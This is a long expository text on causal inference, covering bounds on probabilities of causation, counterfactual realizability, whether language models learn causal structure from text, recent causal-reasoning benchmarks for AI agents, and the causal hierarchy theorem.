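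The unstable features were not simply noise, because as a group they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run. Each run divided that region into different directions. The same thing happens in factor rotation, where the data determine the plane that contains P and S but not which axes to draw in it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders found the right region but not the individual features.

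However, stability is weaker evidence than it may seem. All 96 autoencoders favor sparse descriptions, so a feature could reappear for that reason and not because the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that an interpretable feature is not necessarily unique or identifiable. They cite work in which automatic explanations of features scored well even for networks with random weights. They propose training on pairs of inputs that differ in some concepts. This can separate sentiment from topic if the two sometimes change separately, but not if they always change together.

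More pragmatic researchers reply that features can be useful without being unique. Concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, and adding a suitable direction to a language model's activations can make it refuse requests. Joshi and colleagues accept these successes but ask when they will carry over to new inputs, since a direction that accurately predicts a behaviour sometimes fails to control it.

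Unlike with photographs, researchers can set any activation in a neural network to any value and observe the effect. This measures the effect of moving along a chosen direction, for the inputs tested, regardless of how the researcher found that direction. But it can't show which directions are the real features, because moving along A has just as definite an effect as moving along P.

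## One patient's death: what a perfect trial leaves open

Researchers can run a neural network twice on the same input and change an activation the second time, but doctors can't go back and treat the same patient differently. Suppose a patient took a drug and died, and the family wants to know whether the patient would have lived without it. Even a randomized trial with unlimited participants and no dropouts can leave the answer completely open.

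### Same trial results, opposite answers

Bareinboim and colleagues show this by extending their example of a treatment that is uncorrelated with recovery. Half of all patients take the drug, and the survival rate is 50% among both those who take it and those who don't. This time, a trial has also found the same two rates.

Let X be 1 for patients who take the drug, let Y be 1 for those who survive, and let U₁ and U₂ be hidden fair coins. Two models fit these data. Both have X = U₁, but their equations for survival differ:

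first model: Y = U₂
second model: Y = X·U₂ + (1 − X)(1 − U₂).

In the first model, the drug has no effect. In the second, patients with U₂ = 1 survive only if they take the drug, and patients with U₂ = 0 survive only if they don't. The table lists the four settings of the noise, each with probability 1/4, and shows what actually happens to the patient in bold.

| U₁ (= X) | U₂ | First model, no drug | First model, drug | Second model, no drug | Second model, drug |
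|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **dies** | dies | **survives** | dies |
| 0 | 1 | **survives** | survives | **dies** | survives |
| 1 | 0 | dies | **dies** | survives | **dies** |
| 1 | 1 | survives | **survives** | dies | **survives** |

In both models, the bold entries contain each combination of drug and outcome once, so the records are the same. Every column has two survivors, so a trial finds 50% survival with and without the drug. The models differ on the patient in the third row, who took the drug and died. Without the drug, this patient would still have died in the first model but would have lived in the second.

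The probability that the patient would have lived can also be anything between 0 and 1. A hidden switch, unrelated to the coins, could apply the second equation to a share m of patients and the first equation to the rest. The records and trial results would stay the same, and the probability would be m.

### How many people a treatment helps

Most treatments change the recovery rate, and then a trial reveals something about individuals. Suppose 70% of patients recover with a treatment and 40% without it. As with the trials in which some patients ignored their assignment, we can sort people by how they would respond. Let a be the share who recover only with the treatment, h the share who recover only without it, and r the share who recover either way. Then

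a + r = 0.7 and h + r = 0.4,

so a = 0.3 + h. The treatment makes the difference for at least 30% of patients. It can't do so for more than 60%, because everyone it helps is among the 60% who fail to recover without it. The trial is consistent with anything in this range.

| | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|
| Recover only with treatment | 30% | 60% |
| Recover only without treatment | 0% | 30% |
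| Recover either way | 40% | 10% |
| Recover in neither case | 30% | 0% |

Pearl calls the share a the probability of necessity and sufficiency. If the treatment never harms anyone, an assumption known as monotonicity, h is 0 and a is exactly 0.3. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) classifies monotonicity as an assumption rather than a possible trial result, because no trial can measure the share harmed. A trial can refute it only if the treatment lowers the recovery rate.

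The no-harm assumption implies the first model. The drug doesn't change the survival rate, so if it harms nobody, it helps nobody either. But the family wants to know whether the drug harmed the patient who died, and the assumption already rules that out. The assumption is also doubtful for many real drugs. Drugs that dissolve blood clots, for example, save some stroke patients and cause fatal bleeding in others.

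### Adding records to a trial

Records of patients who chose for themselves whether to be treated can narrow the range. Suppose half of all patients choose the treatment. Of these, 90% recover, as do 70% of those who decline it, so 80% recover overall. Only 70% would recover if everyone were treated. Treating everyone would change the treatment only of those who decline, so at least 10% of all patients must recover because they declined. The treatment would harm these patients. Since a = 0.3 + h, it helps at least 40% of all patients, and the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. The records also refute the no-harm assumption, which the trial alone could not do.

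Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived the general formulas with the same linear programming method that Balke and Pearl used for the cholestyramine trial. Let T be the recovery rate if everyone is treated, N the rate if nobody is, and R the rate in the records. The share a is at least as large as each of

0, T − N, R − N and T − R.

There are also four upper limits, and the smallest one applies. The two data sets cannot give a narrower range without further assumptions. Sometimes the records add nothing, and *Probabilities of Causation* (Li, 2022) examines when they are worth using.

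Splitting patients into groups can also narrow the range. Suppose 90% of younger patients recover with the treatment and 80% without it, while among older patients the rates are 50% and 0%. If the groups are equally large, the overall rates are still 70% and 40%. But the treatment makes the difference for between 10% and 20% of the younger patients and for exactly 50% of the older ones, which gives an overall range of 0.3 to 0.35. Kuroki and Cai applied this idea to a breast cancer study of 192 patients, where it narrowed the range much less than in the invented example. According to *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026), the upper bound fell from 0.237 to 0.168, but the lower bound stayed at zero, so the study still could not show that the treatment made a difference for anyone.

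### The probability of causation in court

Courts ask about people who have already been harmed, so the relevant quantity is the probability of necessity. This is the share of people injured after an exposure who would have escaped the injury without the exposure. Tian and Pearl illustrate it with an imaginary lawsuit over the death of Mr. A, who chose to take a drug for his symptoms.

| Deaths per 1,000 | Drug | No drug |
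|---|---|---|
| Trial | 16 | 14 |
| Records | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer points to the trial, in which the drug hardly raised the death rate. However, half of the people in the records did not take the drug. They died at a rate of 28 per 1,000, or 14 per 1,000 of the whole population. According to the trial, 14 per 1,000 is also the number who would die if nobody took the drug. The non-users already account for all of these deaths, so no user would have died without the drug. The drug therefore killed Mr. A, with probability 1. Terminally ill patients in this example avoid the drug, which explains why so few of its users die.

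The conclusion is sensitive to small errors in the death rates, though. If the true death rate without the drug were 15 per 1,000 instead of 14, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. With 1,000 patients in each arm of the trial, the standard error of that rate would be almost 4 per 1,000. The argument also requires the trial and the records to describe the same population.

In practice, courts have often looked at the risk ratio, also called the relative risk, and required it to be above 2. If there is no hidden common cause, this rule has a justification. Suppose 3% of exposed people fall ill, against 2% of the rest. Without the exposure, 2% of the exposed people would have fallen ill too, so at least a third of their cases are due to it. In general, the probability of necessity is at least

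1 − 1/RR.

A relative risk above 2 therefore makes it more likely than not that the exposure caused the injury. For the risk ratio of 10.73 in Hammond and Horn's study of smokers, the formula gives a probability of at least 91%.

A relative risk below 2 doesn't show that the exposure probably wasn't the cause. In the example with 3% and 2%, the probability that the exposure caused a person's illness could be as high as 1, if it protected some people while making others ill. The probability is exactly one third only if the exposure never protects anyone, which is the no-harm assumption with the roles reversed. A court that rejects a claim because the relative risk is 1.5 is relying on that assumption, probably without knowing it.

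### Dawid's objection

The manufacturer also argues that speculation about who would have lived is metaphysical and that the court should avoid it. The statistician Philip Dawid made a serious case for a similar view in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000). He pointed out that nobody can observe a counterfactual outcome or test the assumptions made about it, although conclusions may depend on those assumptions.

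A doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient does not need such assumptions. If 70% recover with the treatment and 40% without it, and nothing else is known about the patient, the treatment offers the better chance of recovery in both columns of the table of response types. The difference between the columns matters only to a doctor who considers a death caused by treatment worse than one that treatment failed to prevent. Li and Pearl study decisions of this kind, assigning a separate benefit or harm to each response type. If the doctor suspects that the treatment harms some patients, the practical step is to look for a measurable trait that distinguishes them. An ordinary trial among people with that trait would then be enough to test the suspicion.

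In a short reply to Dawid, *A First Course in Causal Inference* accepts that the joint distribution of a patient's outcomes with and without treatment is metaphysical, but argues that the distribution of each outcome separately is not, since a trial can measure each one. More generally, *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives a complete description of the counterfactual probabilities that experiments determine. Even when the data don't determine a probability exactly, they may rule out some values, as in Mr. A's case.

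These calculations assume that every patient has a definite outcome under the treatment not taken. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) identifies this assumption as the main point of disagreement. Pearl believes that adding enough unmeasured variables can turn any probabilistic causal model into a deterministic one, and Dawid denies it. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that such outcomes make sense only if the present state of the universe fixes its entire future. Even then, events after the treatment are difficult to account for. If the patient's survival depended on a truly random event in the following week, there may be no fact about what would have happened without the drug. Tian and Pearl concede this for quantum mechanics but consider the assumption reasonable in medicine, because a patient's genes and physical traits stay fairly constant.

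Dawid's position is strong for decisions about future patients, but it offers less to a judge who has to decide what caused a death that has already happened. Dawid has worked on bounds for the probability of causation, and said in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), "I haven't been able to escape counterfactuals, which annoys me."

A compromise is to make the untestable part an explicit choice. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) separates what experiments can test from an assumption about how a person's outcomes under different treatments are related. If the analyst assumes that the two outcomes are always the same, the probability that the patient who died would have lived under the other treatment is 0. If they are always opposite, it is 1, and if they are independent, it is 1/2. All three assumptions are consistent with the trial, so the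 analyst has to defend the choice on medical grounds.

### Maudlin's doubts about the ladder

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, reviewing Pearl's popular book on the subject, objected that the upper two rungs are not really distinct, because asking what would happen if someone took a drug already means reasoning about a situation that may never occur.

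Pearl replied that there is a technical difference, because a causal graph and observational data are often enough to calculate the effect of an intervention, whereas a counterfactual typically requires the equations themselves. Barbero and Sandu (2023), in *Multiteam semantics for interventionist counterfactuals*, found this defence insufficient because nobody had shown exactly which counterfactuals a graph leaves undetermined. They translated both kinds of question into a formal language and found that each uses the same two operations, observing and intervening, but in a different order. The intervention comes first in "If we treat a patient who then develops a side effect, how likely is the patient to stop the treatment?", whereas the observation comes first in "Would a patient who died after treatment have lived without it?"

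Maudlin seems right that both questions involve hypothetical situations, but the order matters a great deal for evidence. Researchers can answer the first question by treating many patients and watching those who develop the side effect. The two models of the patient's death agree on every question of that sort but give opposite answers to the second.

### Counterfactuals within reach of an experiment

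Experiments can still answer some questions that involve observing first and then intervening. Suppose researchers ask each patient which treatment they would choose, record the answer and then assign the treatment by tossing a coin. If patients answer truthfully, the results for those who wanted the drug but did not get it show how people who would have taken the drug fare without it. The researchers have then measured a counterfactual quantity directly.

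Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, worked out the limits of such methods. They call a distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions produces samples from it. Their main constraint is that each person can go through each causal mechanism only once. Giving the drug to the same patient later doesn't avoid this constraint, because the patient may have changed, for example by developing a tolerance.

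They also allow experiments that change the input to one mechanism but not to the others. Suppose an AI system issues speeding tickets from traffic videos, and auditors suspect that it is biased against red cars. A car's colour might also affect its speed, because other drivers react to it. The auditors can edit the video of a blue car to make the car red. The system then evaluates a red car driven at the speed of a blue one, which repainting the car would not produce if colour affects speed. *A First Course in Causal Inference* mentions that critics regard this kind of mixed counterfactual as unobservable in any physical experiment. It is observable here, as long as the edited pixels are the only way the system can detect the colour.

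Such data can also improve decisions. In one of Raghavan and Bareinboim's simulations, a person wants to stay within a daily limit on social media and can log in by phone or computer, while the platform exploits the person's habits. Here is how often each strategy keeps the person within the limit.

| Strategy | Days within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow the day's inclination | 65% |
| Ignore the inclination and choose at random | 70% |
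| Note the inclination, then use the device that works best for it | 75% |
| Also log in on a random device first, and take the adverts shown there into account | 80% |

Both of the better strategies rely on earlier days when the person recorded an inclination and then chose a device at random.

If researchers could carry out every experiment of this kind, a counterfactual distribution would be realizable exactly when it doesn't require the same variable under two different conditions, either as an outcome or as an intermediate step toward one. The distribution for the patient's death would still not be realizable, because it requires the outcome with the drug, to establish that the patient died, and the outcome without it. No experiment can sample both for one patient.

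*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that if the only assumption is a causal graph, data from the experiments that are possible can't identify any distribution those experiments can't measure directly. An exact answer therefore requires a further assumption, such as no harm.

Counterfactual data can still narrow the bounds. The same paper simulates an addiction programme that must decide who receives counselling, and assigns a positive or negative value to each response type. The average benefit across all participants lies between −1.3 and 1.6, so it isn't clear whether counselling does more good than harm. When participants are separated by whether they would have received counselling anyway, the average benefit is positive for those who would not have (between 5.7 and 11.6) and negative for those who would (between −2.5 and −0.1).

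With only two options, researchers can use an ordinary trial and existing records to find the share of people who would not have received counselling but would succeed with it. They take the success rate in the trial arm where everyone receives counselling, and subtract the share of the whole population who both received counselling and succeeded in the records. With three or more options, this subtraction no longer separates people by which of the other options they would have received. Recording people's own choices before randomizing can then provide information that the trial and the records don't contain.

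## Language models: learning about causes from text

Language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are trained mostly by predicting the next word in existing texts. They never treat a patient or change a price during this training, so some researchers have concluded that they can't learn what such actions would do.

1. A language model in training only observes data and never intervenes.
2. Data from passive observation don't determine the effects of interventions.

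It seems to follow that no amount of text can teach a model what an intervention would do. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a version of this argument by Judea Pearl, who holds that a system that optimizes some property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data" stays on the lowest rung of the ladder of causation.

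The limit on what observational data can determine concerns interventions on the observed variables themselves, which in a collection of texts are words. It applies to questions such as how an author would have continued if an editor had changed the previous sentence. The words can still describe interventions on something else, such as patients, so the limit doesn't rule out learning about causes from text.

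### What a reader of trial reports can learn

Recall the drug whose users have a 74% survival rate, although only 25% of patients would survive if everybody took it. Suppose a collection of texts contains many hospital reports ("of 100 patients who took the drug, 75 survived") and many trial reports ("of 100 patients assigned to the drug by coin toss, 24 survived"). We hide the last number in each report and train a model to fill it in. To predict well, the model must output about 74 for hospital reports and about 25 for trial reports. The 25% survival rate is P(survival | do(drug)). The model can learn it from text alone because the researchers who ran the trials had already intervened.

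The language model still depends on an assumption about where the reports come from. Suppose another drug has no effect, each trial estimates its benefit with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and journals publish only the trials with a positive estimate. The average published benefit is then about 8 points, and a perfect predictor of journal articles would predict that benefit. In the extreme case, a world in which researchers invent their trials could produce exactly the same texts as a world in which they are honest, so the texts alone cannot determine what caused them. Human readers of medical journals have the same problem, which they usually handle by trusting some sources more than others.

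### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call learning about causes from text a loophole in the limit on what observational data can determine. An algorithm could use measurements from many weather stations to infer that altitude affects temperature, but a language model can get the same fact from Wikipedia. They describe the loophole using two causal models, the second of which generates texts about the first. The second model is "meta" if its observational distribution can be used to answer questions about interventions in the first.

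Their example is the correlation between countries' chocolate consumption and their Nobel prizes. Suppose wealth and two other conditions are independent, and each holds for half of all countries. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is wealthy and meets the first condition, and it wins many prizes if it is wealthy and meets the second. Then a quarter of all countries win many prizes, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Someone who reads that wealth affects both, and that chocolate has no effect on prizes, can work out that if every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, a quarter would still win many prizes.

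Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the answer was in their training data and repeating it reduced the training error. They regard this as recitation rather than understanding. They admit that the conjecture is very hard to prove, since a proof would require tracing the relevant facts in the training data.

Some of their results suggest that the claim is too strong. They asked models questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" GPT-3 got 45% of these right and GPT-4 got all of them, although GPT-4 may have seen an earlier version of the test. GPT-4 also correctly answered all six questions about chains of invented things, such as "quab" and "wahrg". Ordinary texts don't mention what causes a wahrg, so GPT-4 must have applied a general pattern to the premises in the question. However, drawing conclusions from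 causal statements is easier than inferring causes from data.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* that language models should not be used to decide whether a causal arrow exists or which way it points. They note that these models predict each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes. If rain makes the ground wet and wet ground makes people walk carefully, the language model will still use the rain to predict how people walk.

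This theoretical argument is weak because the chain rule can represent any distribution, so a model that can take the rain into account can also learn that it makes no difference once the ground is wet. The practical evidence is better. Wu and colleagues found that models' causal judgements depend on word order, irrelevant details and how far apart two things appear in a text. They also showed that researchers can inflate a model's score by including the true answer in the prompt.

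Wu and colleagues propose using language models to generate candidate graphs, which a conventional algorithm then scores against data. In their tests, this combination found better graphs than conventional methods did. But the usual scores are the same for every graph in a Markov equivalence class, so the data can't be used to choose between them. Knowledge from texts would be most useful for making that choice, even if it is sometimes wrong.

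### Varied contexts as a kind of experiment

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues almost the opposite, that language models learn causal structure in text, and that this structure matches causal structure in the world if the texts are well chosen. During training, a model predicts a hidden word from its context, across an enormous number of contexts. Some changes in the context alter the hidden word and others don't. Pietsch compares this to the method of difference, in which a scientist varies one circumstance at a time to see whether the result changes.

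Comparing training to experimentation helps to explain why training needs so many different texts. But an experimenter chooses what to vary, whereas a model learns from texts whose writers chose what to describe for their own reasons. If most articles about an expensive drug describe wealthy patients, the drug's name will predict recovery even if wealth is the only cause. More articles of the same kind wouldn't help. The model would need text that separates the drug's effect from the effect of wealth, such as a report of a randomized trial.

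### Learning to experiment by watching

Text can teach methods as well as facts, and a method for running experiments is useful even where no one has published the answer. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a passive learner could acquire such a method. They simulated systems of five variables and changed the causal graph in every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and measured the others, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable as high as possible. A neural network learned by imitating records of the expert, without intervening itself.

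In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the network had to run its own experiments on graphs in which D had a strong effect on E. It still achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than simpler rules did, such as following correlations or repeating whatever had worked best so far. In another test, only five of ten variables mattered. The network received a cue indicating which five, and it experimented on those five even when that combination had not appeared in training.

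They also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on a game about coloured shapes. The player gets a reward for picking up an object with a unique colour, shape or texture, and has to experiment to find out which of the three properties counts. The prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the properties ever counted. Chinchilla could apply the strategy when the third property counted, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning, and it did so most reliably when they included both.

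These results are consistent with the limit because the expert's records included interventions and their outcomes. Lampinen and colleagues argue in reply to Pearl that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. A follow-up test showed that the network had to intervene in each new system, not just watch it. However, the simulated systems were small, and the expert behaved almost perfectly, unlike most people who write about experiments.

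In *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) train a small language model to prefer informative experiments. They start with a language model because, they argue, its training texts have given it rough knowledge of what affects what. On a simulated system of five variables with a known graph, ACE's median error was 0.61, against 1.99 for a Bayesian method with the same number of experiments. But ACE tries four candidates on the simulated system before choosing each experiment, and a laboratory would have to pay to run all four.

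### Agents that adapt to every change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must have learned if it performs well when its environment changes. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and on the environment. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing it or shifting it. They prove that if the agent knows which change has occurred and always makes the best decision, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the payoff.

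The 80% table shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 0 or 1, without seeing X or Y first, and wins 1 if it is right. Write π for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)). With probability m we set Y to 0, and otherwise we set X to 1, so Y is 1 with probability (1 − m)π. The agent should bet on 1 as long as this is above one half, and therefore switches its bet at

m = 1 − 1/(2π).

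If the agent switches at m = 0.375, π is 0.8, as in the model where X causes Y with no hidden common cause. If Y causes X, π is 0.5, and the agent should bet on 0 for any m above zero.

The theorem also has an approximate version. An agent whose average winnings are always within 0.05 of the best possible could switch anywhere between 0.34 and 0.41, which still places π between 0.76 and 0.84. For small losses, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the loss, and very weak arrows may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under all these changes.

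The theorem rests on several assumptions.

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. This suits a doctor who predicts which patients are at risk, but not one who treats them.
- At least some changes in the environment alter the best decision.
- The agent copes with local interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe.
- The environment is not finely balanced. If a variable affects only how much the payoff varies and not its average, the agent's decisions reveal nothing about that variable.

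Richens and Everitt expect that the first assumption can be relaxed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) covers agents whose actions do change the environment, and shows that the planning horizon matters. An optimal agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need to learn how its actions change the environment's state.

In the theorem, "learning a causal model" means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The agent need not store a graph anywhere, and searching a network's features for one might not give a unique answer. The theorem also doesn't show that training on text produces such an agent. If the training data and the designers' assumptions don't determine the causal graph, no training method can guarantee good decisions under every change. A language model's performance under unfamiliar interventions is therefore a better test than its knowledge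 of familiar ones.

### Recall and inference in recent tests

*Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes recognizing causal relations that a text states or implies from answering questions about what an intervention would change. Many tests were meant to measure the second skill, but a model can do well on some of them without it.

CLadder, a popular test from 2023, generates new yes-or-no questions from causal graphs so that models can't have memorized the answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found that the generator leaves patterns a model can learn instead. Many questions about average effects, for example, only require comparing the first two probabilities in the text. A simple classifier trained on superficial features of the questions scored 87%, about as well as current language models.

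Clarke and colleagues then removed the description of the causal graph, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. On CounterBench, a similar test from a different team, leading models scored close to 50%, which is no better than guessing. But the simple classifier scored 79% there without further training, so CounterBench probably also has patterns that the classifier can use. These results are stronger evidence against trusting high CLadder scores than evidence of what the models can't do.

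Two other tests from 2026 supply new data along with new questions. In *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), a program invents a causal model, a story that describes it and a table of data. Agents can write code to analyse the data, and for some questions the right answer is that the effect is not identifiable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 96% of the tasks with discrete answers, compared with 81% for the older GPT-5.5. These scores are hard to explain as recall, since the causal models are invented. However, the story tells the agent what affects what, so the test doesn't require it to discover the causal graph.

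The harder test in *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 15 experiments to find a fix for a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or hospital ward, whose output has dropped. The system has about 25 controls with realistic names, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so knowledge from texts is an unreliable guide. To pass, the agent must achieve at least 90% of the possible improvement and give a mostly correct causal explanation. The table shows the percentage of systems in which each model reached various stages in its first run.

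| Model | Tested a useful control in the right direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The GPT-6 models usually found a useful control but often missed the right dose or a second control that had to be used with it. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes. A simple program ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. It fixed nearly as many systems as the best model, though it couldn't explain the causes well.

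The agents were free to experiment, so the limit on observational data can't explain these failures. Some of the failures come from poor record-keeping. The test normally shows an agent only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history instead, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%. In a companion test that specified the causal question, the best agents answered more than 90% of the tasks correctly, so choosing what to investigate seems to be much of the difficulty.

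Experimental results may also not be enough if correlations appear next to them. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small models of the same type as language models on simulated systems. In the 50 test systems, X raises Y, but a hidden common cause made the two negatively correlated. All the training questions in this comparison were about interventions, but the models answered them from different kinds of records.

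| Records given to the model | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The model that received mixed records did much better once Xun erased the observations, getting 7 of 9 systems right. Doubling the number of experiments while keeping the observations didn't help. The mistakes persisted in a version with 0.93 billion parameters, but leading language models are far larger and may handle conflicting evidence better.

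### Models trained on simulated causes

Causal foundation models get their causal assumptions from a simulator instead of text. Their developers generate many artificial systems and calculate the true effect of a treatment in each. They then train a neural network to predict that effect from a table of data. The network can estimate an effect in a new data set without further training. Stith and colleagues report that such networks perform very well compared with traditional methods and are much faster.

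The simulated systems used for training supply causal assumptions that the data can't determine. Many of these models assume ignorability, which means that among people with the same measured characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would respond to it. This assumption rules out hidden common causes, and the data can't test it. A network trained only on systems that satisfy this assumption will return an estimate for real data even if a hidden common cause is present.

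Given the 80% table, a network trained on systems in which X causes Y without a hidden common cause would estimate P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) as 0.8. A network trained on systems in which a hidden common cause explains the whole association would estimate it as 0.5. If the training set contains both kinds of system, and they produce this table equally often, a network trained to minimize average squared error would output 0.65, which is wrong for both. A network that outputs probabilities would assign equal probability to 0.8 and 0.5, and a larger table with the same proportions would not change that.

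## What the cases share: the general theorem and the size of the gap

A better network could not determine whether the answer is 0.8 or 0.5, and neither could any other method that uses only observational data. Bareinboim and colleagues proved this in general. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers structural causal models without loops that have finitely many measured variables, each with finitely many values. The theorem has one part for each step up Pearl's ladder.

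- For every model with two or more measured variables, there is another with the same observational distribution that gives a different answer about some intervention.
- For almost every model, there is another that agrees with it about all observations and all experiments but gives a different answer about some counterfactual.

The theorem doesn't make causal inference impossible. It shows that each step up the ladder generally needs an assumption as well as data.

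### A rival for every model

In the drug example, doctors prescribe the drug mostly to resistant patients. The following 1,000 patients match that model exactly and illustrate the claim about interventions.

| | Survived | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 215 | 75 |
| Did not take it | 227 | 483 |

The survival rates are 0.74 with the drug and 0.32 without it, but under intervention the model gives 0.25 and 0.40.

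The proof uses a rival model of Suppes and Zanotti's kind, in which a single hidden variable fixes each patient's symptom, treatment and outcome in advance. In this model, 442 of the 1,000 patients survive whatever the doctors do, so the survival rate is 0.44 under both interventions. The same records therefore fit both a model in which the drug lowers survival by 15 percentage points and one in which it has no effect.

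This rival works if some intervention in the original model changes another variable. If none does, the two models agree about every intervention, and the proof needs a rival with an effect that never shows up in the records. In one such rival, the hidden variable fixes each patient's record as before, but patients survive whenever their treatment differs from the one in their record. Without outside interference, treatment always matches the record. If everybody has to take the drug, however, all 710 patients who would not have taken it survive, and the survival rate rises to 0.925, the highest rate that Manski and Robins's bounds allow.

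The claim about counterfactuals needs a subtler change to the model, because the rival model must also match every experiment. In the original drug model, 7.5% of patients would survive only with the drug and 22.5% only without it. Among the patients who have no symptom and don't take the drug, some (0.8% of all patients) would survive with or without it, and others (47% of all patients) would die either way. To build the rival, we take 0.5% of all patients from each of these two groups and swap what would happen to them if they took the drug.

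The records stay the same, because none of these patients takes the drug. Giving everyone the drug in an experiment would produce the same number of deaths, because each extra death among patients from one group is offset by an extra survival among those from the other. An experiment on the symptom wouldn't reveal the change either, since both groups would respond to the symptom by taking the drug. But 8% of patients would now survive only with the drug and 23% only without it. Bareinboim and colleagues prove their claim by systematically making small exchanges of this kind.

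### What "almost every" means

Some models are exceptions. If every patient who gets a drug survives and every patient who doesn't get it dies, experiments show what would have happened to each patient under the other treatment.

The exceptions have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of possible models. For example, each possible result of a drug trial with two outcomes, survival and death, is a point in a square whose axes are the survival rates with and without the drug. The trial alone determines the share of patients whom the drug saves only if one of the two rates is exactly 0 or 1, which puts the point on an edge of the square. The edges have no area, so a point chosen at random has probability zero of landing on one. The theorem uses a space with many more dimensions, but the exceptions still have probability zero under any smooth distribution over models.

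Real systems are not random draws, as the thermostat example showed for faithfulness. Switches and logic circuits often behave deterministically, and experiments can settle counterfactuals about them. The claim about interventions has no exceptions, so it doesn't depend on treating systems as random draws.

### Assumptions that no data can verify

In the imaginary lawsuit over Mr. A's death, the trial and the records gave an exact answer, but one more death per thousand in the trial would have left the answer completely open. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that this fragility is general. Any set of experimental results that determines all counterfactuals has other results arbitrarily close to it that don't. Their version of the theorem also covers infinitely many variables and holds even if researchers know the order in which the variables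 arise.

Ibeling and Icard connect this to what researchers can verify statistically. They call a hypothesis verifiable if there is a test for which the chance of accepting the hypothesis when it is false stays below a fixed limit at every sample size, and the chance of accepting it when it is true approaches 1 as the sample grows. For example, researchers can verify that two quantities are dependent, but not that they are exactly independent, because a dependence could always be too weak for the sample to reveal. In general, a hypothesis is verifiable only if it would stay true after any sufficiently small change in the probabilities.

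An assumption that let researchers infer every counterfactual from experiments could not meet this standard, because results arbitrarily close to the actual ones would make it false. Researchers could not verify it even if they could run every conceivable experiment as often as they liked. Similarly, no observational distribution determines the effects of every intervention.

But this standard is so demanding that even the claim "this coin is exactly fair" fails it, yet people bet sensibly on coins. Data can still refute an assumption that they cannot verify, as the records in one of the examples above refuted the claim that a treatment never harms anyone.

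### Counting the missing bits

The theorem shows that information is missing but not how much. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures the amount in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the missing answers when given the observational distribution.

Suppose four variables are always equal, all 0 half of the time and all 1 otherwise. One explanation is that one variable is a fair coin and each of the others copies either the coin or another variable that gets its value from the coin. The copying forms a tree with the coin at its root. Cayley's formula gives n^(n−1) such trees for n variables, so there are 64 for four. They all produce the same observational data, so choosing among them takes six more bits, or the answers to six yes-or-no questions. Experiments would provide those answers, because setting a variable to 0 also sets everything that copies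 from it, directly or indirectly, to 0 and leaves the rest random. With 100 variables, the observational data would lack about 658 bits.

When the mechanisms are more complicated, the data leave more of the causal model undetermined. Suppose there is one coin and two layers of m variables each, so that n = 2m + 1. Every variable in the upper layer copies the coin. Every variable in the lower layer is 1 if the coin and all its direct causes in the upper layer are 1, and 0 otherwise. All the variables are then always equal, whichever of the m² possible arrows between the layers are present. A single sentence is enough to describe the data, but with 101 variables, specifying which arrows are present takes 2,500 bits that the data don't provide.

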